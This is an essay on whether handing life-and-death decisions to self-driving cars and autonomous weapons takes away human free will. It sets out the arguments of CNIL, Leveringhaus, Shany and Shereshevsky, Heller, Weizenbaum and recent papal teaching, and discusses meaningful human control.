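# Does handing life-and-death decisions to machines take away human free will?

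## The claim and what it could mean

People delegate a life-and-death decision to a machine when they arrange for it to decide who is harmed and who is not, where a person would otherwise have decided at the time. Engineers do this when they program a self-driving car for a crash it cannot avoid, and armed forces do it when they field weapons that find and strike targets on their own. Strategists have debated automatic retaliation after a nuclear attack. Researchers have proposed programs that would help decide how to treat dying patients who can no longer speak for themselves.

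People take part in a machine's life-and-death decisions at the design stage, when they set the rules, goals or training that determine how it will behave. They may have nothing left to do when a self-driving car crashes or an autonomous weapon fires. Some critics conclude that people lose their free will in the choices that matter most. Others reply that people decide as freely as ever, only earlier. The two sides often mean different things by "free will", and the critics do not all mean the same thing by "lose".

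### The claim in its holders' words

An official version of the claim comes from France, where a 2016 law gave the data protection authority, the CNIL, the task of leading a public reflection on the ethics of digital technology. Over ten months in 2017, some 60 partner organisations held 45 events with about 3,000 participants. Demiaux and Si Abdallah (2017) summarised the results in *Comment permettre à l’homme de garder la main ?* ("How can humans keep the upper hand?"), which sets out six ethical concerns, beginning with delegation. They wrote that machines extend what people can do, but asked whether handing over ever more complex and critical decisions might also erode people's autonomy, their *libre arbitre* (free will). They added that people who think machines are neutral and infallible may be tempted to use them to escape the fatigue of judging and bearing responsibility.

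The claim became more definite as it was repeated. The English summary from the French authority CNIL, *How can humans keep the upper hand?* (2017), has the heading "Autonomous machines: a threat to free will and responsibility", with no question mark. The question mark reappears in *Algorithms and artificial intelligence*, CNIL's page announcing the full translation. *Approaching Ethical Guidelines for Data Scientists*, by the statisticians Garzcarek and Steuer (2019), cites CNIL for the flat statement that delegation "poses a threat to human autonomy and free will".

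In the French original, Demiaux and Si Abdallah raise the worry by imagining a doctor whose diagnostic software outperforms any human. The law still reserves the diagnosis for the doctor, but departing from the software's advice becomes risky, so the machine in effect makes the decision. They reply with the example of APB, the program that assigned French school-leavers to university places. The public was angry at the software because it drew lots for oversubscribed courses, but the lottery was a political choice. The government could have opted for selective admission or paid for more places. When officials opened the code to inspection, they found that the developers had noted which instruction from the administration led to each change. Demiaux and Si Abdallah argue that with a fixed program of this kind, responsibility only seems to disappear, because the crucial choices are now made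 when people set the parameters. For systems that learn from data, they describe a chain of responsibility that runs from the designer through whoever trains the system to the user, and they admit that dividing it up is hard.

In *Digital Normativity*, Fourneret and Yvert (2019) also frame the question in terms of free will. They grant that humans keep control for now, since humans decide how to build algorithms and what to use them for. But they fear where habit leads, and write that what people gain from technology must not come "at the expense of freedom and free will".

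Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the federal transport minister, considered a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could go over the cliff or risk the children's lives. In an automated car, the programmer or a self-learning system would have to make that choice. The commission observed that the programmer might well get the ethics right, but that for the person in the car it would remain an "external decision". Carried to its conclusion, this would mean that humans in life-or-death situations would "no longer be autonomous but heteronomous", a Kantian term for living under a law that someone else has made. TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the business ethicist and commission member Christoph Lütge, carried the headline "Programmers should not decide who lives and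 who dies".

Opponents of autonomous weapons tend to speak of control and agency. The campaign Stop Killer Robots objects in its *Targeting people briefing paper* (2023) that an algorithm, instead of a soldier, decides to use force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) (2026) warns of a "loss of human control and judgement in decisions over life and death". In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, the ICRC says it wants to keep the kind and degree of control that "preserves human agency" and upholds moral responsibility.

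### A car and a drone

Two cases make these statements easier to compare. In one, a self-driving car with a single passenger is moving at speed when its brakes fail, and pedestrians are crossing ahead. If the car holds its course it will hit them, and if it swerves it will hit a barrier and may kill the passenger. Its path depends on rules or training that people fixed before the journey.

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) used a website to put dilemmas of this sort to millions of people. They wrote that humanity had never before let a machine "autonomously decide who should live and who should die" in a fraction of a second and without supervision, and they expected this to happen first in everyday transport rather than in a distant war. Their scenarios simplified real driving by assuming that the car identifies everyone correctly and that every predicted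 death is certain, which they conceded was technologically unrealistic.

In the other case, an officer loads an armed drone with a target profile and launches it over an area. The profile is a general description that sensor readings can match, such as the shape and heat of a certain type of truck, and the drone attacks whatever matches it. The officer has picked the area and the profile but, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, "does not choose, or even know, the specific target(s)", or exactly when or where the drone will strike.

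The cases differ in ways that matter later. Nobody in the car wants a death, and the person who handed over the driving may be the one who dies. The officer wants the drone to destroy something and is far from the danger. The passenger can also expect never to face the dilemma, whereas the officer launches the drone because a strike is likely.

The person's role also varies, and engineers and soldiers describe it in terms of the machine's loop of sensing and acting. An officer who must approve each attack is *in the loop*. An officer who can veto an attack that the drone will otherwise carry out is *on the loop*. An officer who has no part once the drone is running is *out of the loop*. The ICRC (2016) described civilian robotics as moving towards "supervised autonomy", in which operators keep oversight and often the ability to intervene, which places them on the loop.

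A driver can move quickly from one of these positions to another. At what Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving calls Level 4, a driver can hand over the whole task of driving under defined conditions. At Level 5, the car drives itself everywhere. A Level 4 driver who may take back the wheel is on the loop for most of an ordinary journey. But if the brakes fail with a second to spare, the driver has no time to use that veto and is effectively out of the loop. The commission wanted designers to avoid abrupt handovers and to have the car reach a safe condition in an emergency without human help. In both running cases, the person is out of the loop unless a variant gives the choice back.

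### Free will, moral agency and autonomy

*Free will* is the traditional name for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) calls "a significant kind of control over one's actions", but this leaves open which kind. A common starting point, found in another entry of the encyclopedia, is to define free will as whatever control a person needs to be morally responsible for what she does.

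Philosophers have long seen two elements in this control. One is the *ability to do otherwise*, the power to choose differently at the time of a choice. The other is *sourcehood*, which means being the origin of one's act. Aristotle recognized both, since he held that we have the power to act or not to act, and that the origin of a voluntary act is in us. A driver who steers into the barrier normally has both. She could have gone straight on, and the turn came from her, not from someone who grabbed the wheel. But one element can be present without the other. Suppose the steering had secretly jammed to the left and she turned left for her own reasons. She had no alternative, yet the turn still seems to be hers. Theories of free will disagree about which element responsibility requires.

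*Moral agency* is the capacity to act on moral reasons and to answer for what one does. A toddler who releases a handbrake can cause a death without being a moral agent, while the parent who left the child in the car is one.

*Personal autonomy* concerns a whole life more than a single act. Subías-Beltrán (2025), in *Safeguarding Autonomy*, defines autonomy as making decisions on one's own while staying true to one's own motives. Joseph Raz gives the best-known formulation in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he describes the autonomous person as part author of his own life. Authorship can only be partial because nobody picks their parents or their talents, and other people's choices limit everyone's options. Autonomy is therefore different from free will. A conscript who weighs an order and decides to obey it has exercised free will, but the army may still determine most of how he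 lives. Demiaux and Si Abdallah mention a person's autonomy and free will together without making clear which of the two is at risk.

The word "autonomous" means much less when engineers apply it to a machine. Fourneret and Yvert call machine autonomy an "autonomy of execution", meaning that the system runs without human intervention but follows rules that humans established.

### Four readings

The claim that delegation takes away free will can mean at least four things. People may lose the capacity for free choice. They may keep the capacity but lose one chance to use it. They may come to live under someone else's values. Or their capacity may weaken over time. Small changes to the car case show that each can be true while the other three are false.

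A passenger can lose the occasion to choose and nothing else. Suppose she usually drives herself but has borrowed a self-driving car for one trip. The car lets its user set the rule for unavoidable crashes, and the evening before, she thinks it over and tells it to spare pedestrians. The brakes fail and the car hits the barrier. She might have stood by her rule, or fear might have made her steer the other way, but nobody will ever know because she had no say at the point of action. The rule was still her own, and one trip has not dulled her ability to choose. Demiaux and Si Abdallah say that with self-driving cars, a choice made well beforehand replaces one that someone with their own body at stake used to make in real time. That part of their description fits her case. They add that other people make the choice, which is a separate complaint.

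We can isolate the complaint about values by supposing that the manufacturer sets the rule. The rule protects the occupant no matter who else is harmed. She finds it repugnant, but her employer gives her no other way to get to work. This time the brakes fail three tenths of a second before impact, too late for any human driver to make a choice, so she loses no choice that she would have had at the wheel. Awad and colleagues point out that human drivers who survive a crash may not even have realised that they faced a dilemma. She still drives at weekends and argues about ethics with her friends, and her powers of choice are as good as before. But the car she rides in every day kills pedestrians on a principle she rejects. Her position is heteronomous, and it would be even if the manufacturer's principle were better than hers, because the principle would still not be her own.

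Showing how a capacity weakens takes a longer example. Suppose the passenger has ridden in self-driving cars for ten years when the brakes fail on a long descent. She has twenty seconds left. The software displays both courses and waits for her to choose. If she does nothing, it will follow a rule that she wrote herself and still believes in. She therefore has the chance to choose, and no one else's values are imposed on her. She can still choose, but she does so badly, because a decade of letting the car judge every risk has made her slow and vague where she was once quick.

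The German commission warned of this kind of decline, saying that skills that need constant practice, in driving or surgery, may disappear under high automation. Fourneret and Yvert describe how social pressure could lead to the same result. A Belgian judge may overrule software that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, but if the decision turns out badly, critics can accuse the judge of ignoring a verdict more objective than any human one. In their account, people remain free to disobey the software but eventually stop doing so. They cite Étienne de La Boétie, the sixteenth-century writer on voluntary servitude, who thought that the first generation to lose its freedom feels the loss, while later generations serve without regret.

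The last possible meaning is that people lose the capacity to choose. In this version of the case, the twenty seconds and the passenger's own rule stay the same, but this is her first ride, so there has been no slow decline. By handing over the driving, she at once becomes unable to weigh one course of action against another and act on the result, whether the question is the crash or what to have for lunch. The choice is still in front of her, but she cannot make it. This is an odd story, but it is what "machines take away our free will" literally describes if free will is a general power of persons and not something they have on one occasion and lack on the next. Fourneret and Yvert come close to this reading when they warn that humans could "lose their capability to make choices with respect to human dignity", although they describe the loss as taking generations.

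Outside such constructed examples, the four readings may well occur together. Missing occasions to choose could weaken people's capacity to choose, and people who have stopped practising judgement may accept other people's values more readily. But each reading needs its own evidence. For example, a survey in which passengers rejected the manufacturer's rule would show whose values the car follows, but not that the passengers had become worse at choosing.

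It also matters whose freedom is in question. The pedestrians had no choice to lose, whether a person or a program was steering. In the drone case, the officer can no longer look at the particular truck and decide whether to hold fire, but may still agree with everything in the target profile. The analyst who wrote the profile hasn't lost any such choice, and a single decision by the analyst may now govern a hundred strikes.

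## The view that delegation removes the freedom to hold back

When the officer's drone finds a truck that fits its target profile, no person looks at that truck and decides to let it go. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), the political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus treats this as the distinctive loss when armed forces hand killing over to machines, a case he had already made in *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016). He gives the most careful argument that something is lost when the weapon acts, however well people chose when designing it.

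### The argument from human agency

Leveringhaus accepts that an autonomous weapon carries out a targeting decision made by its human programmers, so he does not argue that the machine takes the decision away from them. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the weapon can reliably tell a combatant from a civilian, although he finds it hard to see how any machine could. His objection must therefore apply even to a weapon that kills only people whom its programmers meant to kill and were entitled to kill.

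Leveringhaus answers by comparing the weapon with a soldier under the same orders. A commander decides to kill enemy combatants of a certain kind, and a soldier who later has one in his sights can still refuse to fire. Leveringhaus holds that human agency in war consists in this power to refuse, and he notes that soldiers have often failed to engage the enemy even when ordered to. The weapon has agency of a sort, since it responds to its surroundings and changes them, but once it has settled on a human target it will carry out its program. If humans are also out of the loop, nobody can step in. The decision to kill becomes final when the weapon is launched, whereas the soldier could have revised it until he fired.

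In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the law professors Shany and Shereshevsky quote Leveringhaus's claim that such weapons lack "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target". This claim is about the machine. It applies to people only if nobody can stop the machine from shooting, as an officer can by calling the drone back.

A weapon can be unpredictable without being able to show mercy. If a drone surprises its officer by hitting the second truck instead of the first, it has not chosen to spare the people in the first. Unpredictability is easy to mistake for this ability. Christof Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, remarks that weapons whose behaviour nobody can foresee have something that "might resemble 'free will'".

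It is also not obvious that the power to refuse is worth keeping. On the usual view of the ethics of war, combatants have no moral right to be spared by their enemies, so killing them with a weapon that never hesitates violates nobody's rights. Leveringhaus replies that rights are only part of morality. Many combatants die simply because they were in the wrong place, and pity can be a good reason to spare them even when no duty requires it.

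Heyns, a human rights lawyer and former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, described the same cases as moments when killing is lawful but awful. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he says that people with every right to use force sometimes decide against it because something holds them back. He feared that weapons set to use all the force the law allows would kill people whom human soldiers would have spared.

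### Soldiers who held their fire

The best-known examples come from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), which collects stories of soldiers who did not shoot a helpless or ridiculous enemy in their sights. Walzer calls these enemies "naked soldiers". In one story, from the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw a half-dressed man jump out of a trench and run along the top of it in full view, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admits that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed at a hundred yards, but he also held his fire because of the trousers. He had come to Spain to shoot fascists, and a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature".

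Shany and Shereshevsky build their main argument on the fact that Orwell would have broken no rule by shooting. The laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy combatants, unless these have surrendered or are out of action through wounds or capture, but never require them to. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Kevin Jon Heller (2023) agrees that a soldier may spare a lawful target and that the choice is an ethical one, even though he thinks machines will one day fight more humanely than people. The law sets an upper limit on violence, and Shany and Shereshevsky think its humanitarian purpose depends on people often staying below that limit. They fear that autonomous weapons would attack every lawful target they found, and that war could then become close to total even though each killing was legal.

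That is partly a prediction about how armed forces will program their weapons, and it may be wrong. An officer can confine the drone to a small area for an hour, or write a profile that covers only trucks carrying guns. But these limits work by category, so an officer who never thought to exempt men holding up their trousers can't exempt this one.

Shany and Shereshevsky also say that choice matters apart from compassion. A soldier might hold his fire out of pity, on principle or on a whim, and while he can still do so, the outcome is open for both sides. The attacker need not act as expected in war, and the target can hope to be spared. Once a machine replaces the soldier, they argue, neither the person who deploys it nor the person who faces it can reasonably believe that things might end differently. They count this openness as part of human dignity and connect it with Raz's ideal of personal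 autonomy.

The claim is too strong as stated. The officer doesn't know which truck the drone will strike, or whether it will strike any, since the driver may turn off the road or fog may blind the sensors. Delegation removes only the possibility that somebody will decide against the strike. A man who hears a drone overhead cannot tell whether a pilot is watching him, so he loses hope only if he believes that nobody is. The attacker's loss is more certain, because it does not depend on what anyone believes.

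### Distance and the chance to relent

Before autonomous weapons arrived, much of modern warfare had already taken away the chance to relent. Leveringhaus raises this objection to his own argument, citing the NATO pilots who bombed from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war and never saw their targets. Heller adds the examples of a soldier who fires a rocket at something fifty miles away and a drone operator who sees people as moving smudges on a screen.

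Some older weapons gave their operators even less chance to change their minds. The Mark 46 torpedo, which navies have used since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range once a helicopter crew fires it at a sonar contact. The CAPTOR mine of the Cold War distinguished Soviet submarines from friendly ones by their sound and launched its torpedo automatically.

Leveringhaus answers that the bomber pilot still has to decide whether to push the button. That is true, but the pilot's decision looks more like the officer's decision to launch the drone than like Orwell's, because a pilot at 15,000 feet can't see a detail like the trousers that made Orwell hold his fire. The pilot's and officer's decisions differ mostly in how much time passes before the weapon strikes. A bomb dropped from that height falls for about half a minute, whereas a drone might circle for hours, during which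 a great deal could happen that the officer would have wanted to know. Leveringhaus accepts that if an operator has almost no real chance to intervene, established weapons are morally worse than people commonly assume, and autonomous ones are less exceptional.

In *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a reply to Heller, Schwarz and Renic (2025) deny that the torpedo and the mine are fair comparisons, because the systems that worry critics will use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics. They add that a soldier who fires at a suspected position to make a hidden enemy reveal himself still understands what it is to kill someone. These differences are real, but they don't affect the power to relent, since nobody chose the individual shot when a CAPTOR mine fired either.

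So the loss of the freedom to hold back began before AI, and autonomous weapons extend it to fighting in which, until now, someone was close enough to see the target. Heller concedes that most wars still involve infantry, and that a soldier's compassion in such fighting may decide whether a civilian lives or dies.

### Mercy and massacre

The independence that allows a soldier to disobey an order to shoot, or to hold his fire as Orwell did, also allows him to shoot without an order. Robert Bales, an American staff sergeant, left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and went on a shooting rampage, and the authorities charged him with murdering seventeen civilians. Leveringhaus mentions the case, but only to make a point about which state should pay compensation.

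Heller worries more about soldiers who obey unlawful orders than about men like Bales. Some critics of autonomous weapons value human soldiers because they can refuse an unlawful order to kill civilians. Heller replies that soldiers can also obey such an order, and seem far more likely to, given how many civilians die in deliberate killings. He cites the Early Warning Project, which listed twenty conflict locations where such killings were claiming more than 1,000 civilians a year. These figures indicate how common massacres are, but not how often soldiers refuse to take part, because refusals aren't counted.

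He also argues that compassion does nothing to prevent mistakes, which kill more civilians than malice does. He cites an estimate that misidentification accounted for 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. This is a strong reason to want better sensors, but it doesn't quite justify dismissing mercy, because a soldier who spares a man he mistakes for a fighter has unknowingly saved a civilian.

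Shany and Shereshevsky rest their case on choice, partly because they acknowledge that soldiers' anger and cruelty count against any appeal to their emotions. But Bales also chose to kill. A better answer is to design the weapon so that an officer on the loop can stop a strike but cannot order one outside the target profile. This veto preserves the freedom to hold back, as Orwell did, without the freedom to kill as Bales did. A commander could still load a profile that describes civilians, with or without the veto.

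Schwarz and Renic defend the critics differently. They know of no argument against autonomous weapons that depends on soldiers being mostly good. They also insist that a weapon's autonomy differs from "free will", and that people can criticise the first without presuming that the second exists. They are concerned that a machine takes over a role that used to rest on human judgement, and they ask whether programming a system whose exact actions nobody can know in advance is really the same as deciding to kill in the moment. This answers the charge that the critics treat robots as persons. It also means that their objection can succeed without showing that anyone has lost free will, which is awkward for those who want to state the objection as a loss of free will.

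Heller (2025) disputes this view in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. He asks how a human decision behind each killing is supposed to keep war from descending into barbarism. If the point is that only humans can choose not to kill, he thinks that choice is more likely to make war less humane.

He had given his reasons in the earlier article, which retells another of Walzer's cases. At Anzio, in Italy, during the Second World War, some British soldiers spotted a German who was enjoying the spring day so much that he had not noticed he was exposed. They debated whether to kill him and scared him away instead. Their sergeant said they should have shot him, since he would now tell his friends exactly where their trenches were. Heller agrees with the sergeant, arguing that the German may have gone on to execute prisoners and that an army whose soldiers often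 spare the enemy will lose, which is a disaster if it is defending its country.

The sergeant had a point about the trenches, but nobody could know whether he was right about the rest. The German might equally have surrendered a week later. Leveringhaus's argument requires only that mercy is sometimes right and that a person on the spot can sometimes tell when it is. As Heller notes, Leveringhaus thinks mercy may be wrong towards a militia on its way to commit a massacre.

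The scenario of an army that loses because its soldiers are too kind is also far from what the evidence shows. Heller himself cites figures from the Vietnam War indicating that 90% of soldiers shoot at the enemy in combat, and he concludes that the mere possibility of mercy is too slight to count against autonomous weapons. But those figures measure how many soldiers shoot, not how often they hold back, and someone who shoots in nearly every battle may still hold his fire once. How often that happens is unknown and can't be estimated from Walzer's stories.

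### If the machine kills fewer people

If autonomous weapons turned out to kill far fewer people by mistake, Leveringhaus does not think it would still be right to keep using soldiers so that somebody could hold back. Because killing a lawful target violates no right, he accepts that human agency can be weighed against the number of lives saved. He claims only that the loss of agency is real and that defenders of the weapons must show a large enough gain to justify it. Shany and Shereshevsky likewise accept that their argument might not hold if the machines dramatically outperformed people and considerably reduced suffering.

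Cantrell (2021), in *Arguments for Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, starts from a more favorable view of the weapons and makes a similar distinction. He holds that the loss of human agency is a reason to regulate them but not to ban them.

Heller is closer to these writers than the tone of the exchange suggests. He would permit an autonomous weapon only where it obeys the laws of war at least as well as human soldiers in the same kind of fighting, and he too requires the state that wants to use it to prove this. He expects machines to reach that standard sooner in the air and at sea than in crowded cities, where they may never reach it. They disagree about how much better than soldiers the machine has to be. If soldiers would kill 100 civilians by mistake in a campaign and the weapon would kill 95, Heller would use the weapon. Shany and Shereshevsky would probably say that saving five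 lives was not a dramatic enough improvement. If the weapon would kill only ten, they would probably agree with Heller.

Heyns granted that human compliance with the laws of war is "appallingly low" and that better technology could save many lives, but he argued that the rights to life and dignity rule out fully autonomous killing even then. The freedom to hold back is not enough to support this position, which also requires the claim that killing by machine wrongs the victim. Leveringhaus does not make that claim.

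Any such calculation also has to include combatant deaths. A weapon that kills fewer civilians might kill more soldiers, including some whom a soldier like Orwell would have spared. These deaths are lawful, so a comparison based only on compliance with the law leaves them out.

### Restraint as a program

Engineers might try to build the restraint into the weapon. Heller describes proposals for weapons with fixed rules against attacking anyone they identify as a civilian. An operator could not simply override these rules, and one roboticist would require two people's permission to change them. Such a weapon would prevent an unlawful attack, as a soldier can by refusing an unlawful order. Engineers could presumably go further and program it to spare some lawful targets, such as soldiers who are bathing or asleep.

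Shany and Shereshevsky's other caveat is that a weapon might be built to hold back as people do. Such a weapon would not use force to the legal limit, so their argument from the permissive structure of the law would be much weaker. They are less sure that their argument from choice would be weakened, since the machine's restraint would still be programmed. They see few signs that states plan to build such weapons, and they warn that a machine that imitated human behaviour might reproduce fear and vengefulness along with restraint.

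Programmed restraint would affect the two sides of an encounter differently. The man holding up his trousers would not care whether Orwell or a line of code had spared him. He might even be safer with the code, which would not depend on the mood of the person aiming at him. But a list of exemptions covers only what its writers foresaw, and nobody would have listed his case. A system trained on many examples of restraint might spare people in situations its designers had never imagined. That would restore most of what the target stood to lose, but the officer who launched the system would still have no chance to relent.

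### The demand for meaningful human control

The obvious way to protect someone's power to relent is to leave a person in a position to use it. This is one reason for the demand for *meaningful human control*, which campaigners and many governments also support to prevent errors and to have somebody who can answer for them. The phrase has no agreed definition. A paper from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law defines human control broadly, as the structures that people create to manage the conduct of war. The officer's drone could meet that definition even though nobody can stop it. Only a narrower definition, like the one Shany and Shereshevsky use, protects the freedom to refrain. It requires that an operator, whether in the loop or on it, be able to intervene in the targeting decision while the attack is under way.

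Even a person in the loop may have little control. Schwarz and Renic describe AI-assisted targeting in which staff may have to authorise as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. An officer can refuse in that time, but is unlikely to have learned anything about the target that would give a reason to. Heller accepts that people tend to trust machines too much, but points out that they also overrule machines that are right. He wants humans in the loop only when the weapon is untrustworthy. Under that rule, human control matters only as a safeguard against error.

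It is doubtful that the law already requires such control. Shany and Shereshevsky find no rule in the laws of war that expressly demands it. They consider an appeal to the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that invokes "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience in cases treaties don't cover. But they worry that if humanitarian lawyers stretch this general principle, military lawyers will stretch the principle of military necessity to excuse more violence.

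They find firmer support in human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee, to which both Shany and Heyns then belonged, addressed autonomous weapons in a 2019 comment on the right to life. It said that states should not develop and use weapons lacking human compassion and judgement without first establishing that doing so would respect that right. The comment does not require human control. Shany and Shereshevsky would rather have new treaty rules than rely on either body of law.

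States have discussed such rules mainly in a group of governmental experts that they set up in 2016 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the group negotiate a binding agreement to ensure meaningful human control. The following year the group instead adopted eleven non-binding principles. Under these principles, people may interact with a weapon at various stages of its life and the weapon must operate within a responsible human chain of command, so a government could accept them all and still field the officer's drone.

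The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Governments also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon. According to Cantrell, the American definition includes weapons that an operator can override, while a French definition covered only weapons with no human supervision and no link to the chain of command. A ban based on the French definition would affect very few weapons.

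In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly called for a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Shany and Shereshevsky wrote in 2025 that the expert group seemed unlikely to agree on one and had reached no consensus on meaningful human control. Their assessment predates the outcome, since the group's mandate ran until the convention's review conference in 2026.

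### A lost occasion

The argument from human agency supports only one of the four readings, that people lose an occasion to choose. The officer can still reconsider afterwards and refuse the next launch, so the capacity for choice is intact. The argument doesn't depend on whose values the target profile expresses. Walzer's stories are about soldiers who still had the choice, so they can't show whether people who delegate killing become worse at choosing.

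Shany and Shereshevsky come closer to a general claim about freedom when they say people need to feel that their lives are not scripted in advance. But a soldier much of whose life is scripted can still choose freely what to do about the man in front of him, and their examples concern that choice.

The argument also applies poorly to self-driving cars. Orwell could choose not to shoot, and nobody had to die at that moment. When a car's brakes fail, there may be no harmless option, and a driver could show mercy only by putting herself at risk.

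With weapons, a single launch can also replace many chances to hold fire. If the drone destroys six trucks in an afternoon, the officer has made one decision, whereas a soldier sent to attack the same trucks could have chosen to spare any of them as he reached it.

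## The view that only a person can make a moral decision

Leveringhaus thinks that when the officer's drone hits a truck, it carries out a human decision that nobody can take back any more. Other critics think nobody makes a moral decision about the truck at the point of action. They argue that a machine calculates, but a moral decision takes judgement, which only persons have. The drone therefore can't judge this particular truck, and the officer isn't judging it either.

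### From Weizenbaum to Leo XIV

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum came to this view through ELIZA, a program he wrote at MIT in the mid-1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist by picking out keywords from what people typed and turning them into questions. *The Limits of Computation* recounts that he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. According to *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), a review of the book Weizenbaum wrote in response, some enthusiasts hailed ELIZA as the start of an efficient electronic psychotherapy that would make up for the shortage of therapists.

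In that book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum grants that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, if only in the sense that they can flip coins, and that some of the results may be correct. He objects that a computer will always reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". Readers usually sum up the book as a distinction between deciding and choosing. On this reading, deciding is computation, which a programmer can give to a machine, while choosing comes from judgement, which draws on a human life, and is for people alone.

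Weizenbaum also put the limit more cautiously, writing that nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, so people ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. The word "now" allows that a computer might one day be wise, unlike the remark about unacceptable bases. Angus noticed a larger problem, that Weizenbaum explains at length what is wrong with calculation but hardly says what judgement is. Later writers have explained judgement in quite different ways.

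Pope Francis made the same distinction in a June 2024 speech to the leaders of the G7, which appears in the Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). He said that a machine makes "a technical choice among several possibilities", using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. People also choose, he said, but "in their hearts" they can decide, and deciding requires practical wisdom, which Greek philosophers called *phronesis*. Weizenbaum used the two words the other way round, with "decide" for what machines do and "choose" for what people do.

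Like Fourneret and Yvert, Francis took the example of software that estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending, which may use data such as ethnic origin and credit rating. He objected that human beings keep developing and can surprise us, and that a machine can't take this into account. This is a good reason to distrust the prediction, but a weaker reason to think that only a person can judge, since a judge can't foresee a surprise either. Francis also asked governments to ban lethal autonomous weapons and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

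Pope Leo XIV (2026) based a prohibition on the distinction in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical on artificial intelligence. He argues for it in paragraphs 197 to 200, and USCCB's *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (2026), a summary by the American bishops, quotes the main step. Leo writes that "moral judgment cannot be reduced to calculation" because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. He concludes that it is wrong to entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He is writing about war, but taken literally, those words also cover the car with failed brakes.

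Leo's encyclical supports instilling values in AI systems, though the bishops' summary leaves this out. It also warns, in a passage included in Universitas' *Excerpts from Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, Magnifica Humanitas*, that calling for AI to be "aligned" with human values is not enough unless people can openly discuss the ethical frameworks involved. Instilling values is compatible with the view that only a person can make a moral decision if the values only limit what a machine may do. A program that stops a drone from firing near a school needs no more judgment than a guard rail does. The two are harder to reconcile when the values have to settle a case that nobody foresaw, because the machine then does something that looks much like judging, and Leo needs a reason for saying that it isn't.

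### Can anyone write morality down?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that would hold however good the technology became. They first propose that nobody can codify moral judgement, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles. As the philosopher John Danaher sets out the argument in *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a weapon could exercise moral judgement only if programmers could codify it, and since they can't, no weapon can exercise moral judgement.

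The second premise has respectable support. John McDowell argued in 1979 that applying any moral code mechanically, however subtle the code, will sometimes seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy thinks that moral judgement does not work from general principles at all. Orwell's fascist with the falling trousers is the kind of case they have in mind, because no sensible moral code would include a rule about trousers, and Orwell didn't need one to make his decision.

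*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) makes a similar case about law. Asaro, a philosopher who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, considers how an attacker can tell that a civilian has joined in the fighting and so lost protection. Under ICRC guidance, the civilian's act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be meant to help one side against the other. A civilian who shoots at looting soldiers in self-defence doesn't meet the third condition, but he may look just like one who does, so the attacker has to work out what he is doing and why. Asaro contrasts these rules with those of chess, which players don't have to interpret afresh every day.

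Asaro adds that even a machine that got all these cases right should not decide them. In court, the right to due process is essentially a right to question the rules and how officials apply them, and to appeal to another person's understanding. Weizenbaum worried in 1972 that if no human is responsible for a machine's output, nobody has any basis for challenging it. For Asaro, human judgement is part of justice itself. He would therefore reject an automated judge however accurate it was, much as one might refuse to accept a perfect forecast in place of an election.

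This argument works better for courts than for battlefields. A defendant can ask a judge to reconsider, but the driver of the truck gets no hearing even when the pilot is human. In war, Asaro demands less than due process, but still a great deal, since he wants a considered human decision about the lives at stake in each use of force.

Danaher disputes the first premise of the codifiability argument. With machine learning, programmers don't have to state moral principles, because they give the system a method for drawing its own from many examples. They might also one day copy a human brain in software, which wouldn't require written moral rules either. Danaher wrote this in 2015, and learned systems have since become the norm in AI and, increasingly, in cars. A language model can discuss Orwell's case sensibly even though nobody wrote a rule for it. Asaro's remark that no known system could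 weigh incompatible readings of the law is out of date for the same reason.

McDowell was talking about principles that a person could formulate and apply. A defender could reply that a trained network is still a code, with billions of numbers in it, but McDowell's argument gives no reason to expect such a network to go wrong where a person would not. Francis's version avoids this problem because he counted statistical inference as mere technical choice from the start, but he still has to explain what such inference lacks.

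### Acting for the right reasons

Machines might be unable to make moral decisions because they lack consciousness. Purves and colleagues argue that even a weapon that always chose the same targets as a wise soldier could not do so for the right reasons, because it could not act for reasons at all. On most philosophical accounts, acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to treat some fact as counting in favour of an action. They doubt that anything without conscious experience has beliefs, desires or this ability.

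To show why reasons matter, they imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because the enemy soldiers belong to an ethnic group he hates. He obeys every law of war and kills only lawful targets, but there still seems to be something wrong with sending him. They think a sociopath who feels nothing about killing would trouble us too, and they compare an autonomous weapon to the sociopath.

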